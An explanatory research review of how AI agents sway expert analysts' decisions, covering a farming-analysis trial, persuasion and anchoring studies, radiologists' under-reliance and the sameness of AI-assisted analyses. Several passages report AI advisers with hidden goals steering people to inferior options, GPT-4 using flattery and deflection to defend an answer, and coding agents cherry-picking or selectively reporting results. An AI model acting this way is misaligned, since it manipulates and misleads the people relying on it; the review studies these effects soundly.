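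After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick also reports that participants who followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as the other participants.

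The analysts' answers do not quite establish that they failed to notice the agent's influence, although that is KIberblick's headline. Someone who has to justify a statistical method usually gives reasons for it without naming the person who suggested it. An economist who learned difference-in-differences from a textbook would not mention the textbook. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along.

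The repeated arguments are also ambiguous. There are only so many good reasons to measure yield per hectare, and an analyst who chose it unaided would probably give some of the same ones. Near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain this way. Researchers could estimate how much of the 77 percent reflects copying by comparing these explanations with those of people who chose the same options without an agent.

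The 52 percent were also not clearly mistaken about whose recommendation it was, because they were rating the decision on which the agent's direct influence was least certain. They may have compared the estimate with the threshold and drawn the conclusion themselves, while giving little thought to how the agent had shaped the estimate.

For readers of such a report, though, the participants' state of mind matters less than what they wrote. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A manager who read these explanations would have found coherent reasons for each choice and, in most cases, no sign that the agent had supplied any of them. Many of these reports might have met the US analytic standards.

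### An agent without instructions

The most obvious objection to the trial is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. An ordinary user's agent has no hidden instruction to favour yield per hectare. If that agent were equally likely to propose either option, or if it laid out both, the researchers would have created the problem they found.

Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore ran the agent without an assigned lean. It chose the same five options in 91 percent of the runs, which numbered 123 according to Heil (2026) in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. Five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations. If the agent made each decision separately, it would have to pick the same option about 98 percent of the time to repeat one combination so often. The agent therefore has strong leans of its own on these questions. The coin flips gave different participants different leans,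 but in ordinary use every user would get the same ones, which could make separate analyses more alike.

The check does not show that an uninstructed agent would sway people as strongly. Choosing an option is different from making a strong case for it, and a user might resist a passing suggestion more easily than a sustained argument. But a user may have no occasion to object to a choice the agent makes without comment in the middle of several hundred lines of code. The trial cannot show which effect is stronger, because every participant worked with an agent that had an assigned side.

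### How far the result extends

The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and just under a third had no more than two years' experience as analysts. Many probably had no opinion about how to weight farms until the agent offered one, and it is reasonable to accept a well-argued proposal in that position. An agronomist who had spent ten years measuring yields would be more likely to have a view and keep it. The 86 percent may therefore be too high for analysts who work in their own field, although the 60 percent switching rate suggests that having a view offers limited protection.

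The setting probably also encouraged agreement, because the cooperative was fictional, nobody would gain or lose a subsidy, and participants had no colleagues to consult. The trial covered one task, with invented data and a single main version of the agent. The management scholar Nicolai Foss, whose essay on the trial Heil summarises, warns against assuming that experts generally defer to AI agents at these rates. He takes the trial as evidence that an agent can strongly influence a decision it does not formally make.

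Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had begun, so early results could have influenced the plan. This is a serious concern when a slightly different analysis would make a finding non-significant, but an effect of 72 points would remain under almost any reasonable analysis. The paper reports the two borderline estimates as non-significant.

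The researchers' ties to Anthropic are harder to weigh. Joren and Tamkin work there, and Herdagdelen is in its fellowship programme. The main finding is more credible because Anthropic has little to gain from showing that its product makes customers' decisions without their noticing. It has more to gain from the finding that analysts with the agent worked faster and made fewer serious mistakes. For both findings, people connected to the company designed the task, wrote the agent's instructions and chose the model. An independent replication, with another company's agent and analysts working in their own field, would be more useful than further analysis of the data from these 50 people.

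### Influence without error

Even a perfect replication could not show that any participant chose wrongly, because the researchers deliberately picked options that were both defensible. If they built a true effect into the invented data, they could check which comparison method came closer to it, but no data could show whether the board should care about the typical farm or the total harvest.

The trial compares people whose agent favoured one option with people whose agent favoured the other, so it also does not show that the agent changed what participants would have chosen alone. Some participants may have had a preference that the agent overrode, and others may have had none.

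Researchers can measure harm only if they can rank the options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each decision had one option that the researchers had designed to be best and three inferior ones. AI advisers with a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight, and at least three-quarters of participants still called those advisers helpful. The analysts in the farming trial, by contrast, moved towards choices that were different but, as far as anyone can tell, equally good.

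A board that commissions an analysis from an experienced economist expects the economist's knowledge and priorities to settle the open questions. If the agent's leanings settle them instead, the board gets a competent report that reflects someone else's priorities, or nobody's. Herdagdelen and colleagues mention AI safety research as a field where this matters, because researchers may use an agent to decide how to study the risks of systems like it.

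### Formal and real authority

Foss describes the problem using the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over it. A manager who approves an investment has formal authority, but the person who gathered and analysed the information may in practice have made the decision. In the trial, the analysts kept formal authority over every choice, but the agent had real authority over most of the analytical ones.

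Foss does not think this is always bad, since an agent may lead people to better assumptions or catch errors they would have missed. But he argues that a person overseeing an agent needs to consider alternatives to its framing. A reviewer who adopts the agent's assumptions before looking at the evidence can check everything else carefully and still provide little independent scrutiny.

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. They also want tools to make decision points visible during the work, so that an analyst notices there was a choice of weights, and they encourage analysts to state their own assumptions. Turner thinks users can already achieve some of this by writing standing instructions that require the agent to list its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose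 differently. The trial varied only which side the agent took, so it does not show whether any of these changes would work.

The researchers advise organisations to identify which decisions need a person's own judgement and to set aside time for it. A signature on a recommendation has traditionally been evidence that somebody weighed the alternatives. But in this trial, an analyst could sign a sound report and give good reasons for every choice in it without having considered the other option.

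## Why do experts go along with AI, and when is that a mistake?

An analyst who accepts an AI's answer may have run out of time, wanted to save effort or found the AI's argument persuasive. The analyst may also have sensibly concluded that the AI was more likely to be right, which is not a problem to fix. The other reasons call for different responses, but it is hard to tell from outside which of the four applies. Most experiments on why people accept AI answers used members of the public doing short tasks, so they are better evidence about people in general than about experts.

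### Too little time to adjust

If people stay too close to an anchor because adjusting takes effort, those with more time should move further from a bad suggestion. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. After 15 practice cases, each worker judged 36 students with a statistical model's prediction on screen. The researchers had reversed eight of the model's correct predictions, in cases where they expected workers to know enough to spot the error. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early.

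Workers rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. They rejected only about 10 percent of the other predictions regardless of time, so the extra time seems to have helped them find errors and not just made them more likely to disagree. But the evidence is thin. The estimated effect was 1 percentage point per second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, and Collins suspects a mistake in the published chart because the 10 percent figure is implausibly low.

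A second experiment, with 479 workers, gave the time explanation less support. This time the model lacked three useful facts that the workers could see, such as how many hours a student studied each week. One group worked without AI and had 25 seconds per student. Another group saw the model's predictions and had 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. The table shows how often workers were right when the model was wrong and its confidence was low.

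| Workers | Seconds per student | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | 18 | 36.4% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 | 43.8% |

Lack of time explains little of the gap between workers with and without AI. Seven extra seconds made almost no difference, and workers with AI did far worse than those without it even when both had the same amount of time. Pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment also made as many harmful changes without a countdown as with one.

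### Saving effort

Even analysts who have time to check an AI's answer may not do so, because checking takes effort. Sometimes that is reasonable. Suppose an AI's summaries are wrong one time in 20, and a half-hour check catches half of the errors. An analyst who checks every summary will find, on average, one error per 40 summaries, after 20 hours of work. That is a poor use of time if the summaries are background reading, but worthwhile if a bank will rely on them to lend millions. On this view, analysts over-rely on AI when they put less effort into checking than the stakes justify.

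Direct evidence is scarce. *Judge first, then ask*, a training module for office workers, describes a 2026 experiment in which 77 people did three short tasks with an assistant whose answers contained planted errors. People who let the errors through pasted text five or six times a minute, usually in whole paragraphs, while those who caught them pasted one to three times a minute and often edited the text. This fits the effort explanation, but nobody was assigned to paste more or less, so people who knew less about the subject may have both pasted more and missed more errors.

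In a large experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists took about 4 percent longer when they had access to an AI's predictions. This suggests they weren't using the AI to avoid looking at the X-ray, which should have made them faster. Most of them had a reason to hurry, because they earned a fixed fee per case.

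### Persuasive replies

Unlike a program that scores mammograms, a chatbot can also argue for its answer. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, using the chat logs of consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help them recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. There were 244 consultants in total, according to *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026). The researchers analysed the 4,339 prompts of the 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's answers.

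In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes three stages in GPT-4's replies to consultants who questioned a recommendation. At first, the replies gave more statistics and analysis to support it. When the consultants pressed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. After still more questions, they combined claims of credibility, logical argument and friendly "we" language. One reply included an apology for the confusion, then a suggestion that the user had not supplied any financial data.

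When consultants questioned GPT-4 to test its answer, it gave them more reasons to accept it. However, a good human analyst would also answer a challenge with more evidence, and would keep a sound conclusion. To identify undue persuasion, researchers would need to compare the replies GPT-4 gave when it was right with those it gave when wrong, and count how often consultants gave in. Walsh reports the tactics but not that count. The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that the investment task may have had no correct answer, and that GPT-4 is a 2023 model.

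Newer evidence addresses the second objection, at least for persuasion in general. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than human persuaders did, including skilled ones with strong incentives to succeed. This endangers an analyst's judgement only if the AI is also persuasive when it is wrong.

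### Arguing back less

People may also resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants talked with an AI instructed to change their minds. The AI presented itself to some participants as a person and to others as an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more persuaded.

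Tomaino and Jung propose that people argue less with AI because they enjoy changing someone's mind but see no point in trying it on a machine. Arguing makes people harder to persuade because they have to think of reasons for their own view. To test this explanation, the researchers told participants that the AI could change its position, gave them the goal of persuading it, or replaced the conversation with a message they couldn't answer. In each case, the AI's persuasive advantage over a supposed human shrank or disappeared.

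A rival explanation is that people simply trust AI more. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to opposing messages they believed came from an AI. They considered the AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Both explanations could be partly right, but they predict different results for one-way messages. If greater trust were the whole explanation, the AI label should have helped there too, and in Tomaino and Jung's experiments it did not.

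How far this applies to analysts at work is uncertain. The consultants at Boston Consulting Group did argue with GPT-4, perhaps because they had a recommendation to defend. An analyst with no view of their own has less basis for arguing, and many participants in the farming trial may not have had one.

### The objection that this is ordinary learning

Collins objects to calling any of this bias without further proof. Rastogi and colleagues told their workers that the model was 85 percent accurate, and chose practice cases on which it was that accurate. In the first experiment's test, the predictions shown to workers were right only 58 percent of the time. Workers who relied on the model were acting sensibly given what the researchers had told them. Collins compares this to a child saying a coin is normal and then flipping two heads, which would hardly change a parent's mind about the coin.

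His objection applies even without deception. Rastogi and colleagues found that workers with AI did worse than unaided workers when the model was wrong, and took this as a sign of anchoring bias. But anyone who gives any weight to imperfect advice will do worse when it is wrong. They could avoid this only by ignoring the advice completely, which would also lose the benefit when it is right. In the second experiment, the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice nearly cancelled out. Unaided workers were right 61.9 percent of the time overall, and the four groups with AI were right between 61.0 and 61.9 percent of the time.

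This is a strong argument against diagnosing bias from errors alone, but some concern about the workers' behaviour remains. If the first experiment's chart is accurate, workers with 10 seconds accepted errors they could have spotted with 25, and the claimed accuracy was 85 percent in both conditions. They were learning from the advice, but they also had knowledge they had not yet used. Collins notes that disagreement rates cannot show whether people adjust gradually from the AI's answer or accept it unless they see a clear reason not to.

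### What a disagreement tells the expert

Suppose an expert is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no cases and an AI on 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 56 | 14 |
| Expert wrong | 24 | 6 |

The expert and the AI disagree on 38 cases. The AI is right on 24 of them (63 percent) and the expert on 14, so an expert who knows nothing else about a case should defer to the AI. Always deferring produces 80 correct answers, never deferring produces 70, and deferring in a random half of the disagreements produces 75 on average.

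An expert who always defers to the AI abandons a right answer for a wrong one in 14 cases out of 100. A researcher who counted only those cases would report serious automation bias, even though deferring raised the expert's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

Experts can do better still if they know when to hold firm. Suppose this expert holds firm in 10 of the 38 disagreements and is right in seven of those. The total rises to 84 correct answers, which is better than either could achieve alone. When the expert's errors and the AI's are unrelated, the expert should hold firm if they are more likely than the AI to be right on that particular case. For example, an expert who is usually right 70 percent of the time, but 90 percent of the time on cases like this one, should keep their answer when an AI that is right 80 percent of the time disagrees. They will be right in 69 percent of such disagreements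 (odds of 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8).

Suppose instead that the expert and the AI tend to make the same errors, so that both are wrong on 15 cases out of 100 rather than six, while each is as accurate overall as before. They then disagree on only 20 cases, and the AI is right on 15 of those, or 75 percent. An answer they share is right only 81 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when their errors are unrelated. An expert who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will therefore be too confident whenever it agrees.

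### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well experts make this calculation. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. In the first of three designs, radiologists saw each patient once. In the second, they saw the same patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. In the third, they judged each patient without AI and later with it. In the second and third designs, the researchers could compare each radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without AI.

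Chest conditions often have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not improve their assessments on average. The predictions improved assessments when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

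To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability. They fitted this formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from one's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Radiologists who update correctly give a weight of 1 both to this evidence (b) and to their own assessment (d). In the model that best fitted the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the AI about a quarter of the correct weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. Rastogi and colleagues use a similar formula to define the opposite error, anchoring bias, as a weight on the AI above 1.

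A radiologist might put the chance of a condition at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a score that is eight times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the score is new evidence, the odds should rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only 34 percent.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If the AI's high score reflects only a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, the score adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 20 percent. The radiologist still raises it to 34 percent, which is too high in this case but would be much too low if the AI's score were independent of the radiologist's reading.

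An expert who makes this mistake can even adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition and the AI gives one of them a score of 25 percent. Taken alone, that score suggests a higher risk than average. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow might have expected the AI to give 60 percent, so 25 percent should be reassuring. In 22.5 percent of assessments, the AI's prediction pointed one way when taken alone and the other way once the radiologist's own reading was considered. Access to the AI made those assessments about 4 percentage points worse on average.

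These results explain how experts can be both too resistant to AI and misled by it. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, also co-wrote a 2025 editorial calling for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release announcing the editorial (RSNA, 2025), he said "we're stuck between distrust and dependence". However, few radiologists in the experiment openly distrusted the AI, and only 16 percent thought it was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it.

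The experiment has limits. The AI was an academic system from 2019 that gave probabilities without explanations, and the radiologists had only 50 example cases to get used to it. People with longer experience of a tool might learn how much weight to give it. The answer key was expert opinion, although the main results held when the researchers constructed it in other ways.

Ordinary people also update their beliefs in ways that Bayes' theorem does not easily explain. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Participants changed their judgements more when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them than when they had been unsure. Someone who is nearly certain has more room to change their judgement, but should also need stronger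 evidence to do so.

### How common is under-reliance?

Like the radiologists, people in other studies have failed to get the full benefit of a good AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

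When the AI is stronger than the person and the task is only to pick an answer, that shortfall is evidence of under-reliance. A person who accepted every answer would match the AI's score, so a lower score means their changes introduced more errors than they removed. The overall figure of 0.23 is harder to interpret, because a team also falls short when a strong expert defers to a weak AI.

The experiments in that review date from 2020 to 2023, and most involved older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues considered only experiments from 2022 and 2023. It has since reappeared in the same research group's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI showed an average gain of 0.53 over people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested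 the AI alone, the combination fell an average of 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average is a good prediction for a particular workplace. The second comparison also sets a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people override good advice partly because they want to contribute to decisions they are legally responsible for, and merely approving the AI's answer feels wrong. People also underestimate how accurate the AI is and may trust human judgement more, although the forecasting experiment described earlier found that people gave similar weight to advice from an AI and a human expert. Collins found signs of the urge to contribute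 in data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, where people could adjust an algorithm's forecasts. They ended up about as accurate as the algorithm when they could adjust every forecast slightly, but made the results worse when they could change ten forecasts as much as they liked.

Under-reliance may also lessen with practice, though this has a downside. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies of corporate credit rating, each over three sessions, with an AI that was more accurate than its users. The further the AI's rating was from a user's first estimate, the more inclined the user was to revise, but they moved a smaller share of the way towards the AI's rating. For example, a user might move one grade when the gap was two grades (a weight of advice of 0.5), and two grades when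 the gap was six (0.33). Since the AI was more accurate, users probably lost accuracy by holding back when they were furthest from it.

Over the sessions, users' first estimates also grew closer to the AI's advice. Users may have learned from the AI to rate companies better, or only learned to predict its ratings. Either way, their first estimates became less independent of the AI, even though they made each one before seeing its rating. Additional information from another source reduced the similarity.

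### When deference is an error

Frequent agreement with an AI therefore doesn't prove that an analyst is wrong to defer to it, and neither does an occasional wrong answer. Three signs are better evidence, and the first is that the analyst accepts bad advice as readily as good advice. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One analyst accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones, and gets 74 cases right. Another accepts 90 percent of the right answers but only half of the wrong ones, and gets 82 right. They accept similar shares of the AI's answers overall, 90 and 82 percent, but the first analyst does worse than the AI alone and the second does better.

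The first analyst would do better to accept everything and score 80. So someone who cannot tell good advice from bad can do best by always deferring to the AI, provided it is more accurate than they are. The mistake is then the organisation's, if it relies on that person to catch errors. Although Rastogi's workers were described as anchored, they did distinguish between predictions, rejecting reversed ones several times as often as the others.

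The second sign is that the expert gave up relevant information that the AI lacked. A radiologist who knows that a patient has no cough has a reason to doubt an AI that diagnoses pneumonia from the image alone. Deferring is not always a mistake when the expert has extra information, since it may be irrelevant or too weak to outweigh the AI's evidence. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) offers organisations a way to check whether their experts have useful information that an algorithm lacks. Among patients whose records look the same to the algorithm, the auditor checks whether those the doctors judged to be at higher risk fared worse. If so, the doctors know something that the records do not contain. The researchers found this in a hospital where the screening tool was arguably more accurate than the doctors, so an AI's better record does not by itself justify leaving the expert out.

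Finally, experts are wrong to defer to AI when a question depends on values and they treat it as a technical one. An AI's record at predicting harvests is no reason to accept its view on whether a cooperative should care more about the typical farm or the total crop. In the farming trial, analysts sided with the agent in 86 percent of analytical decisions, some of which involved choices of this kind. An analyst could reasonably reach the same answer as the agent by asking what the cooperative's members wanted, but one who adopts it only because the agent is usually right hasn't found out what the members want.

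## Does AI make analysts' hypotheses and methods more alike?

When analysts make the same mistakes, consulting more of them adds little. The majority-vote example showed this for analysts who copy one source outright, but analysts who share an AI usually have some errors in common and others of their own. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 when two analysts' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. If n analysts are equally accurate and every pair's errors correlate at r, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

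effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent opinions a group's estimates are equivalent to, using a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. If each analyst's error has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has an error variance of v/n, because estimates that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. Shared errors do not cancel. If the analysts' errors have correlation r, the variance rises to (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r), which is the variance expected from only n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent opinions. For five analysts at r = 0.6, that is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5.

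| Correlation of errors | Five analysts are worth | Twenty analysts are worth | Upper limit, however many analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula applies to errors, so analysts who agree because they are all correct lose nothing. Judgement calls have no errors to correlate, so researchers can only compare the choices that people or AI agents make.

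### Coding agents and human research teams

In an earlier project, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 of those teams, chosen at random, with two AI agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task 20 times without human help.

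The agents made a narrower range of choices than the human teams on some decisions and a wider range on others. The table shows the share of teams or runs that made each choice at least once.

| Choice | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the sample to 13 countries from an earlier study | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Include Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Use a multilevel model that groups people by country and year | 25% | 5% | 0% |
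| Measure changes in the flow of immigrants | 10% | 60% | 40% |

Alizadeh and colleagues also coded 174 possible decisions for every statistical model that a team or agent ran. They measured the overlap between each pair of models by dividing the number of choices the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The median overlap was about 0.45 for pairs of human models and for pairs of Claude Code models, but 0.70 for pairs of Codex models. By this measure, Codex's models were much more alike than the human teams' models. Alizadeh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity, which is true of the number of models it ran (359, against 342 for the humans).

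Claude Code's result may also overstate how much its runs differ from one another. It ran 1,058 models, about 53 per run, and the comparison pools models from the same run with models from different runs. If twenty analysts each received the same list of fifty varied models, the pool would look diverse even though all twenty had done the same analysis.

The three groups reached similar conclusions. Two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs found support for the hypothesis, compared with eight of 72 human teams.

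Alizadeh and colleagues then tried two biased prompts. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy changed some of their methods but barely changed their estimates or conclusions. Telling them to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis had a much larger effect on Claude Code, which then found support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates hardly changed. It more often left out any rule for deciding what would count as support. The number of Codex runs that found support rose only from three to five.

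### How much the model and the instructions matter

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) report a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs of four models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family. The agents tested three hypotheses, each on its own data set, including whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate and varied the instructions, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging a search for favourable results.

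The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those two extremes, depending on the data set. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect by comparison. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of all runs, including 57 percent of those with the most aggressive instructions. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between instructions but did not close it.

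A third experiment suggests that an agent's choices depend heavily on which model it runs. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in an American stock fund. To measure market efficiency, all the agents running Opus 4.6 chose variance ratios, while 87 percent of those running Sonnet 4.6 chose autocorrelation. Both are accepted measures. The agents also split over whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares. The typical estimate was a rise of 6.1 percent a year in dollars and a fall of 4.6 percent a year in shares.

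All 150 agents estimated change over time with the same kind of trend regression. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58 percent of the 164 human teams used an approach based on relative changes, which no agent chose. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the wording of their instructions may have favoured a trend regression.

In all three experiments, agents given the same data and question did not all produce the same analysis. In the two that varied the instructions, a stated belief had much less effect than an order to find support. In the immigration experiment, such an order changed Claude Code's conclusions but not its estimates, whereas Bertran and colleagues found that it also lowered the p-values in two of their three data sets.

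The evidence is mixed on whether agents' methods are more alike than people's. Gao and Xiao found that agents used a narrower range of methods than human teams, Alizadeh and colleagues found a narrower range for only some choices, and Bertran and colleagues had no comparable human group. In the farming trial, the uninstructed agent made the same five choices in 91 percent of runs, so a single model can make nearly the same choices each time when it faces a few either-or decisions.

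Variation between runs of a model is also a poor substitute for variation between people. An economist may avoid a measure after seeing it fail in a particular market, and a colleague can learn from hearing why. Chance differences between two runs of the same model show that there was a choice to make, but they don't reflect different knowledge.

These findings may soon be out of date. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave newer agents the data from a well-known 1994 economics paper and asked for the most statistically compelling result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the data made that analysis look favourable.

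### How many analysts share a tool

Similar habits matter more when many people in a profession use the same agent. Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of the respondents, 81 percent had tried AI in their research, but only 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week. Among economists, 39 percent did.

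Of those who used coding agents, 86 percent used Claude Code and 31 percent used Codex, the next most common. If those shares hold across the profession, two agent users picked at random would both use Claude Code about 74 percent of the time. They might still run different models, which matters because Opus and Sonnet measured market efficiency so differently.

Respondents had signed up for a study that offered free access to Anthropic's product, so the survey probably overstates enthusiasm for AI and may overstate Claude Code's share. But the survey is nine months old, and adoption has probably grown since.

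### Hypotheses and ideas

Analysts also use AI earlier, to suggest explanations worth testing. The closest experiments are about creative work. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) recounts Doshi and Hauser's 2024 finding that access to AI improved people's individual short stories but made the stories more alike. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed earlier brainstorming experiments, including one in which participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94 percent of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, while Penn Today's *Does AI limit creativity?* reports that the ideas of people without AI were all unique.

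The toy task was an extreme case. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports an increase of 0.33 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical score with AI would be higher than about 63 percent of scores without it. The effect also appeared in essays and artworks from outside the laboratory, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*.

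How people use AI affects how varied their ideas are. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants' ideas became more diverse than their first attempts when the AI asked questions instead of making suggestions. In the product-idea experiments of *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), better prompts made ideas more varied, but people without AI still produced the most varied ideas. The researchers also had a model make each idea bolder, but this backfired because many of the ideas converged on similar features, particularly scents.

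An intelligence analyst listing explanations for a troop movement has far more evidence to work from than someone inventing a toy. That evidence rules out many explanations, so AI has less room to narrow the list. But with fewer explanations left, it is also more serious if every analyst omits the same one.

There is less evidence about professionals, and it is less direct. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that scientists who adopt AI publish 67 percent more papers, but that research using AI covers a roughly 5 percent narrower range of topics. This is a correlation, and scientists may use AI mainly where data are plentiful, which would concentrate work on those topics even if AI had no effect on their thinking.

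Experienced forecasters have so far shown no clear sign of convergence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Forecasts moved towards what AI models would later predict, but Spiro could explain this by the fact that they also moved towards the true outcome. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. It also used the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, when few forecasters could have had much practice with ChatGPT.

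### Using several different models

Analysts who consult models from different companies may get fewer independent opinions than the number of models they use. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent opinions. The majority answer was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent expected if the models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases.

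Using models from different developers hardly helped. Their average correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same developer, and the most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mixing developers helped more, but also that more accurate models make more similar errors.

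Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent opinions on such questions. That comparison favours people, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. A mistake that most people make would count as the right answer, so the comparison misses some of the errors people share.

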